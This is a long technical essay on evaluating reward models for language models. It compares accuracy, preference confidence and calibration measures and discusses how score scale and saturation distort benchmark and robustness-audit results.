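Accuracy doesn't require a common scale, so an evaluator can compare a model whose scores run from −30 to 30 with one whose scores run from 0 to 1. For a generative judge, accuracy needs only the verdict, so an evaluator can compute it even if the provider of a closed model doesn't release the probabilities behind that verdict. Accuracy is also easy to interpret, and it fits the usual label, which records only which response won.

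### Harder tests as an answer to hidden weakness

This doesn't yet deal with cases like Schrödinger's cat, where a correct ranking rested on a margin of 0.01. A defender of accuracy can reply that the test was too easy. If a model can barely separate a right answer from a wrong one, it should make mistakes when the pairs are closer or when more wrong answers compete, and those mistakes will lower its accuracy. A model whose margins are small only because its scores are on a small scale will pass the harder test, as it should.

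Adding candidates makes small differences in accuracy larger. Suppose one model ranks the right answer above a wrong one 95% of the time and another does so 90% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, their chances of ranking the right answer above three wrong ones are 86% and 73%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 13.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this format. Except in one domain where several answers can be right, each item has one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users, and covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, for example, drops from 94.3% to 75.3%, and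 gets only 37.5% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u". The format can't explain the whole drop, because a model with a 94.3% chance of winning each of three independent comparisons would still win all three 84% of the time.

These scores also track how well reward models perform when only the order of responses matters, as in best-of-16 sampling. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and best-of-16 results on seven other tests.

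Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, give the same reward models a pairwise test and a best-of-N test. A model passes a best-of-N item only if it scores the winning response above every response in a list of at least two losers. Accuracy was 17.5 points lower on average than in the pairwise test, and the models' scores were more spread out. On harmlessness, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same pairwise accuracy, at 66.3% and 66.1%, but scored 49.7% and 29.9% in the best-of-N test. The defenders expect a harder test to expose hidden differences like this one. Safety policies may explain some of Gemini's drop, since Zhou and colleagues note that these policies sometimes lead generative judges to return neutral verdicts on harmful material. Best-of-N results also generally agreed better than pairwise results with how well the models chose among five responses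 on outside benchmarks.

Making the pairs closer is more difficult than adding candidates, because the labels get worse. Sun and colleagues assume in their theory that annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. RMB's labels come from GPT-4, and on a sample of pairs they matched human annotators only 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. If a model's ranking contradicts the label on a very close pair, the evaluator may not know which is wrong.

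Newer reward models also do well on tests that were once hard. The Skywork model above got 42.1% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced an 8-billion-parameter model that gets 93.5% on them and 86.5% on RewardBench 2. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the original RewardBench is close to saturation.

### Testing models where they disagree

One way to keep a test hard is to build it around the models being tested. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (PMDC). They took 1,000 prompts, generated five responses to each with models from a pool of 20, and had ten reward models score every response. They rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models, they selected the ten response pairs on which the two models' rescaled margins differed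 most, 450 pairs in all. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better response in each pair. On a sample of 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

The best reward model agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs and the worst on 24.9%. These figures are not comparable with ordinary accuracy. When two models disagree about which response is better, one must be right and the other wrong, so the average is about 50% however good the models are. The ranking is informative, however, and it is very different from the ranking on other hard tests:

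| | RewardBench 2 | RMB best-of-N | PMDC agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 82.5% | 24.9% (last of 10) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8% | 51.7% | 91.6% (first of 10) |

Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate the robustness of the newer model. They may be right, but some of the disagreement may be about taste. In one of their examples, about a lemming that jumps off a cliff, both answers correctly debunk the myth of mass suicide. Claude prefers the more comprehensive answer, while a Skywork model prefers the shorter one.

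PMDC is also weak support for the claim that only order matters, because it uses the size of the margins to select the test pairs. Cubing one model's scores would leave its rankings unchanged but could change which pairs it is tested on. A single extreme score would shrink all of a model's other rescaled margins, so its test pairs would mostly be ones where the other model's margin was large. If judgements with large margins are more often right, the model would be at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to its rankings.

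### Imperfect rankings and the size of scores

The proposition about best-of-N requires a perfect ranking, and high accuracy is not a close substitute. Suppose there are 100 equally likely responses, and a reward model orders 99 of them perfectly but ranks the worst one first. It misorders 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. Best-of-N returns the worst response whenever it is among the samples, which happens about 4% of the time with N at 4, 15% with N at 16 and 99% with N at 500. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a larger N can make it easier to find responses that exploit a reward model's errors. Mean preference confidence would not reveal much either, since only 2% of the pairs are misordered.

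*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a modified sampling method that is optimal even with an imperfect reward model, as long as the learned reward is close to the true one in expected squared error. This guarantee depends on more than the order of responses, since cubing the scores would break the condition without changing the ranking.

The order of responses also doesn't show whether the top-ranked response is good. If all N responses are bad, a perfect ranking returns the least bad one. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) therefore adds an "outside option" to the training choices, so that a positive score means a response is acceptable. Measuring preference confidence wouldn't solve this problem, because confidence also depends only on the difference between two responses' scores.

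The order argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the size of each score affects how strongly training pushes the policy towards a response. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x, y)/\beta}$$

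*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\hat r$ preserves the true order of responses, this policy has a higher expected true reward than the starting one. The proof requires only mild conditions, mainly that the starting policy gives every response some probability and that the responses are not all equally good.

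The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be tiny. If the original scores of the four responses in the earlier table are the true rewards, a starting policy that chooses each response equally often has an average true reward of 0.625. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy under the original scores raises this average to 1.51. The best policy under the scores divided by 100 raises it to only 0.64, while the best policy under the cubed scores raises it to almost 2.00 by choosing the first response nearly every time. Best-of-N gives the same results with all three sets of scores.

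Rescaling solves part of the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) proves that subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any difference of scale or shift between two reward functions. This would undo the division by 100 but not the cubing. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a stronger transformation to create extreme rewards for its RLHF experiments, raising the size of each score to the eighth power and keeping its sign. Razin and colleagues also show that a policy can learn very slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if the model gives likely responses nearly equal scores.

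Sun and colleagues could not have detected such effects, because they judged every reward model by best-of-500 sampling. They chose this method partly because training a separate policy for each of 12,000 set-ups would have taken too much compute. Their results support the argument that only order matters for sampling, but don't show whether it holds for reinforcement learning.

Harder tests can also miss failures on kinds of text they don't include. A benchmark of clean English text contains no random usernames or translated responses, however subtle its wrong answers are. Developers can build a separate accuracy test for each disturbance, and Malik and colleagues list existing ones for typos and for other languages, but developers can do this only for disturbances that somebody has thought of. When translation lowered the confidence of Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B but not its accuracy, a defender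 of accuracy could fairly say that the number of correct choices had stayed the same. The drop in confidence matters for those choices only if smaller margins make reversals more likely on untested text.

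## The case for calibration: low confidence is sometimes right

Suppose 100 people compare two responses and 55 of them prefer the first. A reward model that gives the first response a 0.95 probability of being preferred agrees with the majority, and its margin is wide enough that most perturbations wouldn't change the ranking. But the model is overconfident, because the correct probability is 0.55. On this third view, more confidence is better only until it matches how often people prefer the response.

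When 55 of 100 votes favour the first response, the Bradley-Terry loss already pushes a model towards giving that response a probability of 0.55, just as it favours a probability of 0.9 when one label in ten is wrong. The average loss over the 100 votes is 0.69 at a probability of 0.55 and 1.38 at 0.95. For a model that gives the first response a probability of $q$, mean preference confidence over the same votes is $0.55q + 0.45(1-q)$, or $0.45 + 0.1q$, which keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1. An evaluator who used this measure to choose between models would therefore pick an overconfident model at 0.95 over a calibrated one at 0.55.

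### How often people disagree

Annotators often disagree about which response is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two sets of preference pairs that several annotators had labelled independently. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

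When the researchers sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, most came down to taste or to an ambiguous request. Length was the most frequent cause. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators split over which they liked. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. (The sorting is itself a matter of judgement, and the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately.)

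Developers usually keep only the majority's choice for training, so a 3–1 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels and another on every individual vote, and compared how much probability each gave to the response it ranked higher. They also tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. These are the averages on MultiPref:

| | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote | Skywork 27B |
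|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

A calibrated model should predict a probability near 0.5 on ties, but the Skywork model's predictions are far from that. Training on every vote lowers confidence, as expected from the loss, but it does so on the clear pairs too. The standard models' margins looked similar on pairs that divided annotators and pairs where they agreed, regardless of which labels were used in training.

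### Disagreement and ignorance

A reward model can also have low confidence because it can't identify the better response, even though every informed person can. A single probability doesn't show whether low confidence comes from this limitation or from disagreement among people.

Suppose a model gives its pick a probability of 0.55 on each of 200 pairs. Half of the pairs are matters of taste, and 55% of people share the model's preference on each one. The other half are matters of fact on which everyone agrees, and the model picks the right response on 55 of the 100. If the evaluator collects one vote per pair, about 55 votes in each half will match the model's pick, so accuracy, confidence and calibration will be about the same for both halves. But the model has nothing left to learn about the matters of taste, while a better model could pick the right response on every factual pair and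 give it a probability near 1.

An evaluator could see the difference by collecting several votes per pair. The evaluator would then average, over the pairs, the squared gap between the model's probability for the response it prefers and the share of annotators who chose that response. On the matters of taste this error is zero. On the factual pairs the gap is 0.45 when the model is right and 0.55 when it is wrong, so the average squared error is 0.25.

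Another approach is to have the model produce more than one number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. Suppose response A is certain to get a 5. Response B wins half the time if it is equally likely to get a 2 or an 8, and also if it is equally likely to get a 3, 4, 6 or 7. In the paper's interpretation, a wide distribution is a sign of uncertainty, and separate peaks can represent annotators who disagree. But separate peaks don't always indicate disagreement, because a model might also put half its probability on 2 and half on 8 when it is uncertain whether B's main claim is true.

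Training on individual votes gives the distribution a firmer basis. Zhang and colleagues used such votes to train reward models that learn both the average of annotators' opinions of a response and how much those opinions vary. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen divisive pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, and their models scored 0.16 higher than standard ones.

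### Matching the share of annotators

Disagreement doesn't have to appear as a small margin. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small ensemble, in which reward function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and the weights sum to 1. The ensemble's probability for response $y_1$ over $y_2$ is the total weight of the functions that rank $y_1$ higher:

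$$\hat p(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x, y_1) > r_j(x, y_2)\big]$$

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the total weight of the reward functions that score $y_1$ higher matches the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$. The error is the average squared gap between the two. Two reward functions that rank the responses differently, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, can match a 55–45 vote exactly, even if both have very large margins. A developer then trains one policy on each function, so that different policies reflect different tastes.

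A few reward functions are enough for a rough match, for the same reason that opinion polls work. A random sample of $k$ people estimates a vote share with an expected squared error of at most $1/(4k)$, so five reward functions copied from five random annotators would have an expected error of at most 0.05. In experiments on four datasets, ensembles of two to four trained models had a lower error than any single deterministic model could achieve. That is a weak baseline, however, because a deterministic model gives the majority's choice a probability of 1. Its squared error on a 55–45 pair is therefore at least 0.20, whereas one Bradley-Terry model with a preference confidence of 0.55 would have no error. The result supports using ensembles over treating the majority as unanimous, but leaves open whether they beat one well-calibrated reward model.

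Votes on pairs also can't always distinguish groups of annotators with different preferences. If half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50 and nobody likes B best. Every pair also splits 50–50 if all six possible orders are equally common, but then a third of annotators like B best. Even a correct vote share doesn't determine what a policy should do with it. Halpern and colleagues note that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that mirrors public opinion.

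### Expected calibration error

Most test sets have only one label per pair, which rules out comparing a probability with a vote share. Evaluators can still group judgements with similar probabilities and check how often they are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts $n$ judgements into bins by the probability that the model gives its pick, and computes

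$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of judgements in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average probability. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs and three bins:

| Probability of the pick | Pairs | Average probability | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
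| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 30 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| All | 100 | 0.765 | 0.70 | | 0.065 |

The model's judgements at 0.95 confidence are no more reliable than those at 0.80. If a developer lowered the overconfident judgements to 0.80, ECE would fall from 0.065 to 0.020 and accuracy would stay at 70%. Mean preference confidence would drop by almost three percentage points, so an evaluator relying on it would conclude that the correction had made the model worse.

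ECE also has a serious weakness, because a model can score perfectly on it without being informative. If the model in the example gave every pick a probability of 0.70, its ECE would be zero, but the probabilities would no longer help find the picks most likely to be wrong. A reward model that gives every response the same score also has an ECE of zero, because its implied probability is always 0.5 and a coin toss between the responses would be right half the time. Evaluators therefore need to report ECE alongside accuracy, or use a score such as log loss or the Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and uninformative probabilities.

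### Whether calibration follows accuracy

A separate measure of calibration would add little if the most accurate reward models were always the best calibrated. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) checked whether they are, using RewardBench 2 and all the Bradley-Terry reward models on its leaderboard. For each prompt, they converted the scores of the one correct and three wrong responses into four probabilities that sum to 1. They then pooled the probabilities for all responses, right and wrong, into ten bins and computed ECE.

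Models with low ECE tended to be accurate, and the correlation with the overall benchmark score was strong but imperfect. Part of this correlation follows from how ECE is calculated. If a model gives its pick almost all the probability on every prompt, this version of ECE is half its error rate, so 90% accuracy gives an ECE of 0.05 and 70% accuracy gives 0.15. For such models, ECE adds no information beyond accuracy. At the opposite extreme, a model that gives all four responses the same score assigns each a probability of 0.25, and its ECE is zero because exactly a quarter of the responses are correct.

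The correlation was strongest for Focus, which tests staying on topic, and for Safety. It was weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a response can be more or less on topic, which lets confidence track quality, while one small slip ruins a proof or breaks an instruction. Sample size could also explain the pattern. Focus and Safety have 495 and 450 prompts, while maths has 183 and precise instructions 160. In the list of leading models that Malik and colleagues published with the benchmark, the reward models that output scores range from 35% to 45% on precise instructions and from 77% to 98% on Focus. With 160 prompts, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about four points. That is enough to change the order of models that all lie within ten points of each other, which would weaken the ranking's correlation with calibration whatever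 the task.

Language models used as judges can rank chatbots accurately and still misjudge how much better one is than another. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight judges compare responses from 55 chatbots, fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to the verdicts, and compared these with strengths fitted to human votes, using the Elo scale from chess. The judges put the chatbots in nearly the right order, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98, but most of them exaggerated the differences. Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-26B-A4B had rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.98, yet their average errors were 27.5 and 55.9 Elo points. An error of 55.9 points is enough to give one of two evenly matched chatbots a predicted 58% chance of winning.

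Kargi and Salinas attribute the exaggeration to recording only who won, which counts a 9–8 win the same as an 8–2 win. They replaced each win or loss with a probability based on the difference between the judge's scores, which cut the average error to 17.9 points. The comparison concerns whole chatbots instead of single responses, but it supports Zang and colleagues on one point, because the size of a judge's preference contained information that the verdict left out.

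Calibration can also improve during training when accuracy does not. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a generative judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward for picking the right response and a penalty for ratings far from the labelled ones. In 78% of cases, all the verdicts sampled for a pair picked the same side, so they earned the same reward for the pick but could still incur different penalties. The researchers also rewarded the judge for using each rating about as often as it appears in the labels. The mismatch between the judge's ratings and the labelled ones fell from 33% to 8%, without any loss of accuracy.

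Raj and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, though not in the sense that ECE measures. Their figure shows only that the judge used each rating about as often as it should, which it could do while giving those ratings to the wrong pairs. Further training increased the mismatch in rating frequencies and lowered accuracy.

### Equally good answers

Accuracy can't be measured on a pair of equally good responses, because neither order is correct. A calibrated model should give each response a probability near 0.5 of being preferred. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 has 102 prompts for this situation. One asks for a colour of the rainbow, a question with seven right answers and many wrong ones.

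Each prompt in the subset faces two tests. A reward model passes the accuracy test if it scores every right answer above every wrong one. It passes the margin test if the gap between the worst right answer and the best wrong one is larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose red gets 5, green 4.5 and violet 4. If brown gets 2, the gap is 2 and the spread is 1, so the model passes both tests. If brown gets 3.5, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the model passes only the accuracy test. The final score is

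$$0.6 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.4 \times \text{margin}$$

Since both distances come from the same model's scores, changing the scale of the scores makes no difference.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that the subset is too lenient because it allows any spread among right answers that is smaller than the gap. The paper calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. For example, a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 has at least two correct answers, Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles with a partner. A Skywork reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores imply a probability of more than 99.9999% that Djokovic is the better answer. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored higher than Farah,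 at −18.8.

To measure this, Viswanathan and colleagues treat score differences up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ as ties. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response beats a worse one by more than $\varepsilon$. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Suppose there are only good and bad responses, the two groups' average scores are one unit apart, and random variation moves each score by up to half a unit. Then

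$$D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{Spec}(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(2 - \varepsilon)$$

With no tolerance, discriminative ability is perfect and specificity is zero. Increasing the tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, and their average never exceeds 5/6. A threshold halfway between the groups would make both perfect, because every good response would get one score and every bad response another.

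Real reward models don't come with a known threshold, so the researchers use reward clustering to group responses. They score each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the model's internal units each time, to see how unstable its score is. They use the scores and their spread to estimate the probability that two responses are really within a distance $\Delta$ of each other. Responses go into the same cluster only if this probability is above a cutoff for every pair in it. They then assign the clusters whole-number rewards in order.

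For the Skywork models, $\Delta$ is 10 and the threshold is 0.8. Taken at face value, a margin of 10 means a preference confidence of 0.99995, yet the method can ignore it. This suggests the scores are far from calibrated probabilities, although the researchers chose the settings using only 13 handwritten prompts. The measure of instability probably contributes less than it seems to. With a threshold above 0.5, an unstable score can only prevent a merger, so the method amounts to a fixed tolerance that becomes stricter for uncertain responses. That would fit the finding that scoring each response more times didn't help.

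On the Ties subset, clustering changed the results as follows (all figures are percentages, before and after):

| | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Official Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

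Before clustering, the four models almost always ranked right answers above wrong ones, but they treated fewer than half of the pairs of equally good answers as ties. Clustering raised specificity in all four models, but it reduced discriminative ability slightly in the Skywork models and more in the others. It also lowered all four official scores, because a model fails a prompt's accuracy test if any wrong answer lands in the same cluster as a right one. The specificity figures depend on the doubtful assumption that all wrong answers to a prompt are equally bad.

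The researchers also trained policies on raw and clustered rewards, in 24 comparisons across four reward models. Clustered rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in ten comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as "no difference". In one of those 14, the score on a maths test with Skywork V2 fell from 51.6% with raw rewards to 33.4% with clustered rewards. One of the three clustered runs had collapsed, which made the average too uncertain for the fall to count as significant.

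### When low confidence is still a fault

Zang and colleagues have a good reply to much of this, because in many of their test pairs the choice depends on a factual error, not on taste. Informed people don't split 55–45 over whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition or entanglement, so near-even confidence on that pair can't reflect disagreement. The model either fails to detect the error or gives it far too little weight.

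An advocate of calibration can accept this and still object to the remedy. If a model is right on only 55% of clear pairs, then 0.55 is a well-calibrated probability, and scaling up its scores until they imply 0.95 would make its calibration worse. The model needs to be right more often, and low confidence on clear pairs is useful evidence of that. But an evaluator who rewards confidence directly also rewards overconfidence.

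The same objection applies to drops in confidence. If a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly both before and after translation, and its average confidence in its picks falls from 0.95 to 0.80, translation has corrected its overconfidence, but Reward Auditor could report the change as a vulnerability. Most of the models that lost confidence after translation had nearly the same accuracy on the chat pairs as before, so some of those drops may have been corrections too. Effect sizes alone don't show whether the original confidence was too high.

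The reply is also weaker for safety, where Reward Auditor found drops about as often as in chat. Whether a model should refuse a request is often disputed. In MultiPref, for instance, annotators split between a response that answered a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and one that refused. RM-Bench labels one response to each safety prompt as correct, but people may still disagree about which is better. If several people voted on each safety pair, an evaluator could run the audit separately on the pairs where they were nearly unanimous, since a loss of confidence on those pairs would be hard to justify.

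## Whether confidence can be compared between models

Scaling up model B's scores raises its preference confidence without changing its rankings or making it more robust to perturbation. With margins ten times as large, B's mean preference confidence would be 0.683 instead of 0.525. But the perturbation that lowered its margins by 0.4 would now lower them by 4, so its accuracy would still fall from 80% to 0%.

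Multiplying the scores also changes the measured drop in confidence. The perturbation lowers B's mean preference confidence by 0.099 on the original scores and by 0.586 on the multiplied scores. An evaluator who tolerates a drop of up to 0.1 would pass the original version and fail the multiplied one, although both make the same choice on every pair.

The example also assumed that the perturbation lowers the margins of all three models by 0.4. If B's scores are on a tenth of A's scale, the same change to the text might lower B's margins by only 0.04, and B would still rank all four pairs correctly. B's mean preference confidence on the original pairs is 0.525 in either case, so it can't be used to tell whether B is fragile or has a smaller score scale.

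What matters is the size of a margin relative to the changes that ordinary perturbations cause. Suppose a perturbation lowers margins by $\delta$ on average, and the changes are roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, whatever the original margin. A correct judgement with margin $m$ then reverses with probability

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta - m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an average fall of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, a margin of 3 reverses about 1% of the time and a margin of 0.1 about 57% of the time. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies $m$, $\delta$ and $s$ alike and leaves both figures unchanged.

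### How much score ranges differ

The Bradley-Terry loss relates the difference between two scores to the probability that one response is preferred, so in principle two models fully trained with it on the same data should have comparable confidence. But developers use different data, and many use different objectives. ArmoRM, for example, combines 19 separate ratings, such as correctness and verbosity, into one score.

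The resulting ranges differ greatly. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) had five public reward models score pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a pronoun was male or female. They averaged the margins for each occupation, then took the mean absolute value across occupations. The last column below applies the logistic function to that value.

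| | RewardBench score | Mean absolute margin | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 0.002 | 0.5005 |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 0.072 | 0.518 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 0.293 | 0.573 |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 1.253 | 0.778 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 26.975 | above 0.999999 |

Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute Eurus's figure to its unbounded scale and compare models only on measures that depend on the sign of the margin. The 13,000-fold difference between Eurus and ArmoRM is surely mostly due to scale, but some of it could be a real difference in sensitivity to pronouns. These figures can't separate the two, so they don't establish that Eurus has a strong preference between pronouns and ArmoRM a very weak one.

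Margins can also differ when score ranges are similar. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post from the AI newsletter Interconnects, reports results for several reward models on the same 985 prompts. The standard deviation of the preferred responses' scores was 3.2 for a strong model and 3.3 for an older OpenAssistant model, but the mean margin was 2.64 for the strong model and 0.82 for the older one. In this case, the model with the larger margin was also more accurate, at 76% compared with 59%.

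The figures in Interconnects don't support its suggestion that models with larger margins should be less sensitive to numerical noise, such as the small differences that arise from processing more texts at once. Raising the batch size from 1 to 20 texts changed the number of correct pairs by 11 for the strong model and 10 for the OpenAssistant model. However, these are net changes, so more reversals may have cancelled out in one model than in the other.

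Some models score responses within a fixed range. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward to predict user satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4, so its margins can't exceed 3. About half of its judgements on the normal pairs in RM-Bench have a margin above 0.2. The logistic function converts a margin of 0.2 to a probability of 0.55, but the judgements with margins above 0.2 are right 87% of the time.

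### Saturation

Large scores cause a different problem, saturation, because the logistic function flattens at both ends. If a margin falls from 8 to 5, preference confidence falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9933. With the same scores divided by ten, it falls from 0.69 to 0.62.

Saturation can reverse the direction of an average change. Suppose a perturbation lowers the margin from 8 to 5 on 90 pairs and raises it from 0.5 to 1.5 on the other 10. The model ranks all 100 pairs correctly before and after.

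| | Original scores | Scores divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean preference confidence | +1.4 points | −5.8 points |
| Cohen's d for the drop in confidence | −0.23 | 2.1 |
| Cohen's d for the drop in margin | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The ten pairs near zero outweigh the 90 saturated ones on the original scores, so Reward Auditor, which tests only for drops in confidence, would report no effect. On the smaller scores, it would report a very large one.

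### What scale does to the Reward Auditor results

The scale of the scores comes from a different source in each of the three families of reward model that Zang and colleagues audited. Like Lambert and colleagues, they omit $\beta$ for DPO models, which makes the margins ten times as large as those of the implicit reward when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the starting model is unavailable, they set its probability to 1, so a response's score is its log-probability, which is usually lower for longer responses. At an average of −1 per token, a 300-token response scores −300 and a 250-token one scores −250, a margin of 50 that comes entirely from length.

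A generative judge writes an explanation before giving its verdict. The explanation may already determine the verdict, which would push the verdict's probability close to 0 or 1 however difficult the comparison was.

Cohen's d removes part of the problem. If all of a model's confidence changes shrink by the same factor, their average and standard deviation shrink together and d stays the same. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, so it scales changes in small margins by nearly the same factor. ArmoRM's margins are small, so its effect sizes are probably close to what its raw margins would give.

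Mean confidence adds little to accuracy when a model is saturated. If most margins are in the tens, nearly every preference confidence is close to 0 or 1, and their mean almost equals accuracy. Eurus-RM-7b should be saturated, given its margins on pronouns, but in the audit, extra spaces in the prompt changed its accuracy and left its mean confidence the same. Either its margins are much smaller on the chat pairs than on pronouns, or its scores were rescaled, or one of the two figures is wrong.

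So the audit gives better evidence about whether a given model loses confidence than about which model loses the most. Translation had an effect size of 0.50 for ArmoRM and 0.39 for Eurus, but that doesn't show that ArmoRM is more fragile.

Comparing a model only with itself, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez recommend for margins, keeps the scale fixed. It doesn't undo saturation, as the example with 100 pairs shows. Calculating d from changes in margin instead of changes in confidence would be a simple improvement. Multiplying all the margins by a positive constant would not change d, and the calculation needs no new labels and uses scores that Zang and colleagues already have. However, a few very large changes would have more influence on d, because the logistic function would no longer limit them.

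### Fitting a scale to labels

If the aim is a probability, an evaluator can fit the scale. Temperature scaling divides every margin by one number, $T$, chosen to minimise the log loss on labelled pairs. Platt scaling multiplies the margin by $a$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$p_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma(m/T), \qquad p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(am + b)$$

*On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025), a study of predicting bugs in software changes, notes that temperature scaling and Platt scaling both need labelled data separate from the training set, and that neither changes a model's accuracy. For preference pairs, this is true of temperature scaling, but Platt scaling can change accuracy because it adds a constant, $b$. With $a$ at 1 and $b$ at −0.1, a margin of 0.05 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.488. Swapping the two responses gives the other one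 0.463, so the probabilities add up to only 0.95. *RewardUQ* includes each pair in both orders when it measures calibration. If Platt scaling is fitted to data arranged this way, the best value of $b$ is zero.

For models A, B and C, fitting one multiplier ($1/T$) to the five pairs gives these results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean preference confidence, original scores | 0.805 | 0.525 | 0.725 |
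| Fitted multiplier | 2.05 | 6.2 | 0.44 |
| Mean preference confidence, fitted scores | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.623 |

Five pairs are far too few for a real fit, but they illustrate its effect. B's margins grow because its picks are right more often than its small scores imply. C's margins shrink because it made one confident mistake. After the fit, B is slightly ahead.

B may still be the more fragile model. If the perturbation lowers all three models' original margins by 0.4, it lowers B's fitted margins by about 2.5 and C's by about 0.18, so B again loses all four correct rankings while C keeps all of its own. The fit sets the unit by how often the model agrees with the labels, which doesn't measure how far a typo or a translation moves its scores.

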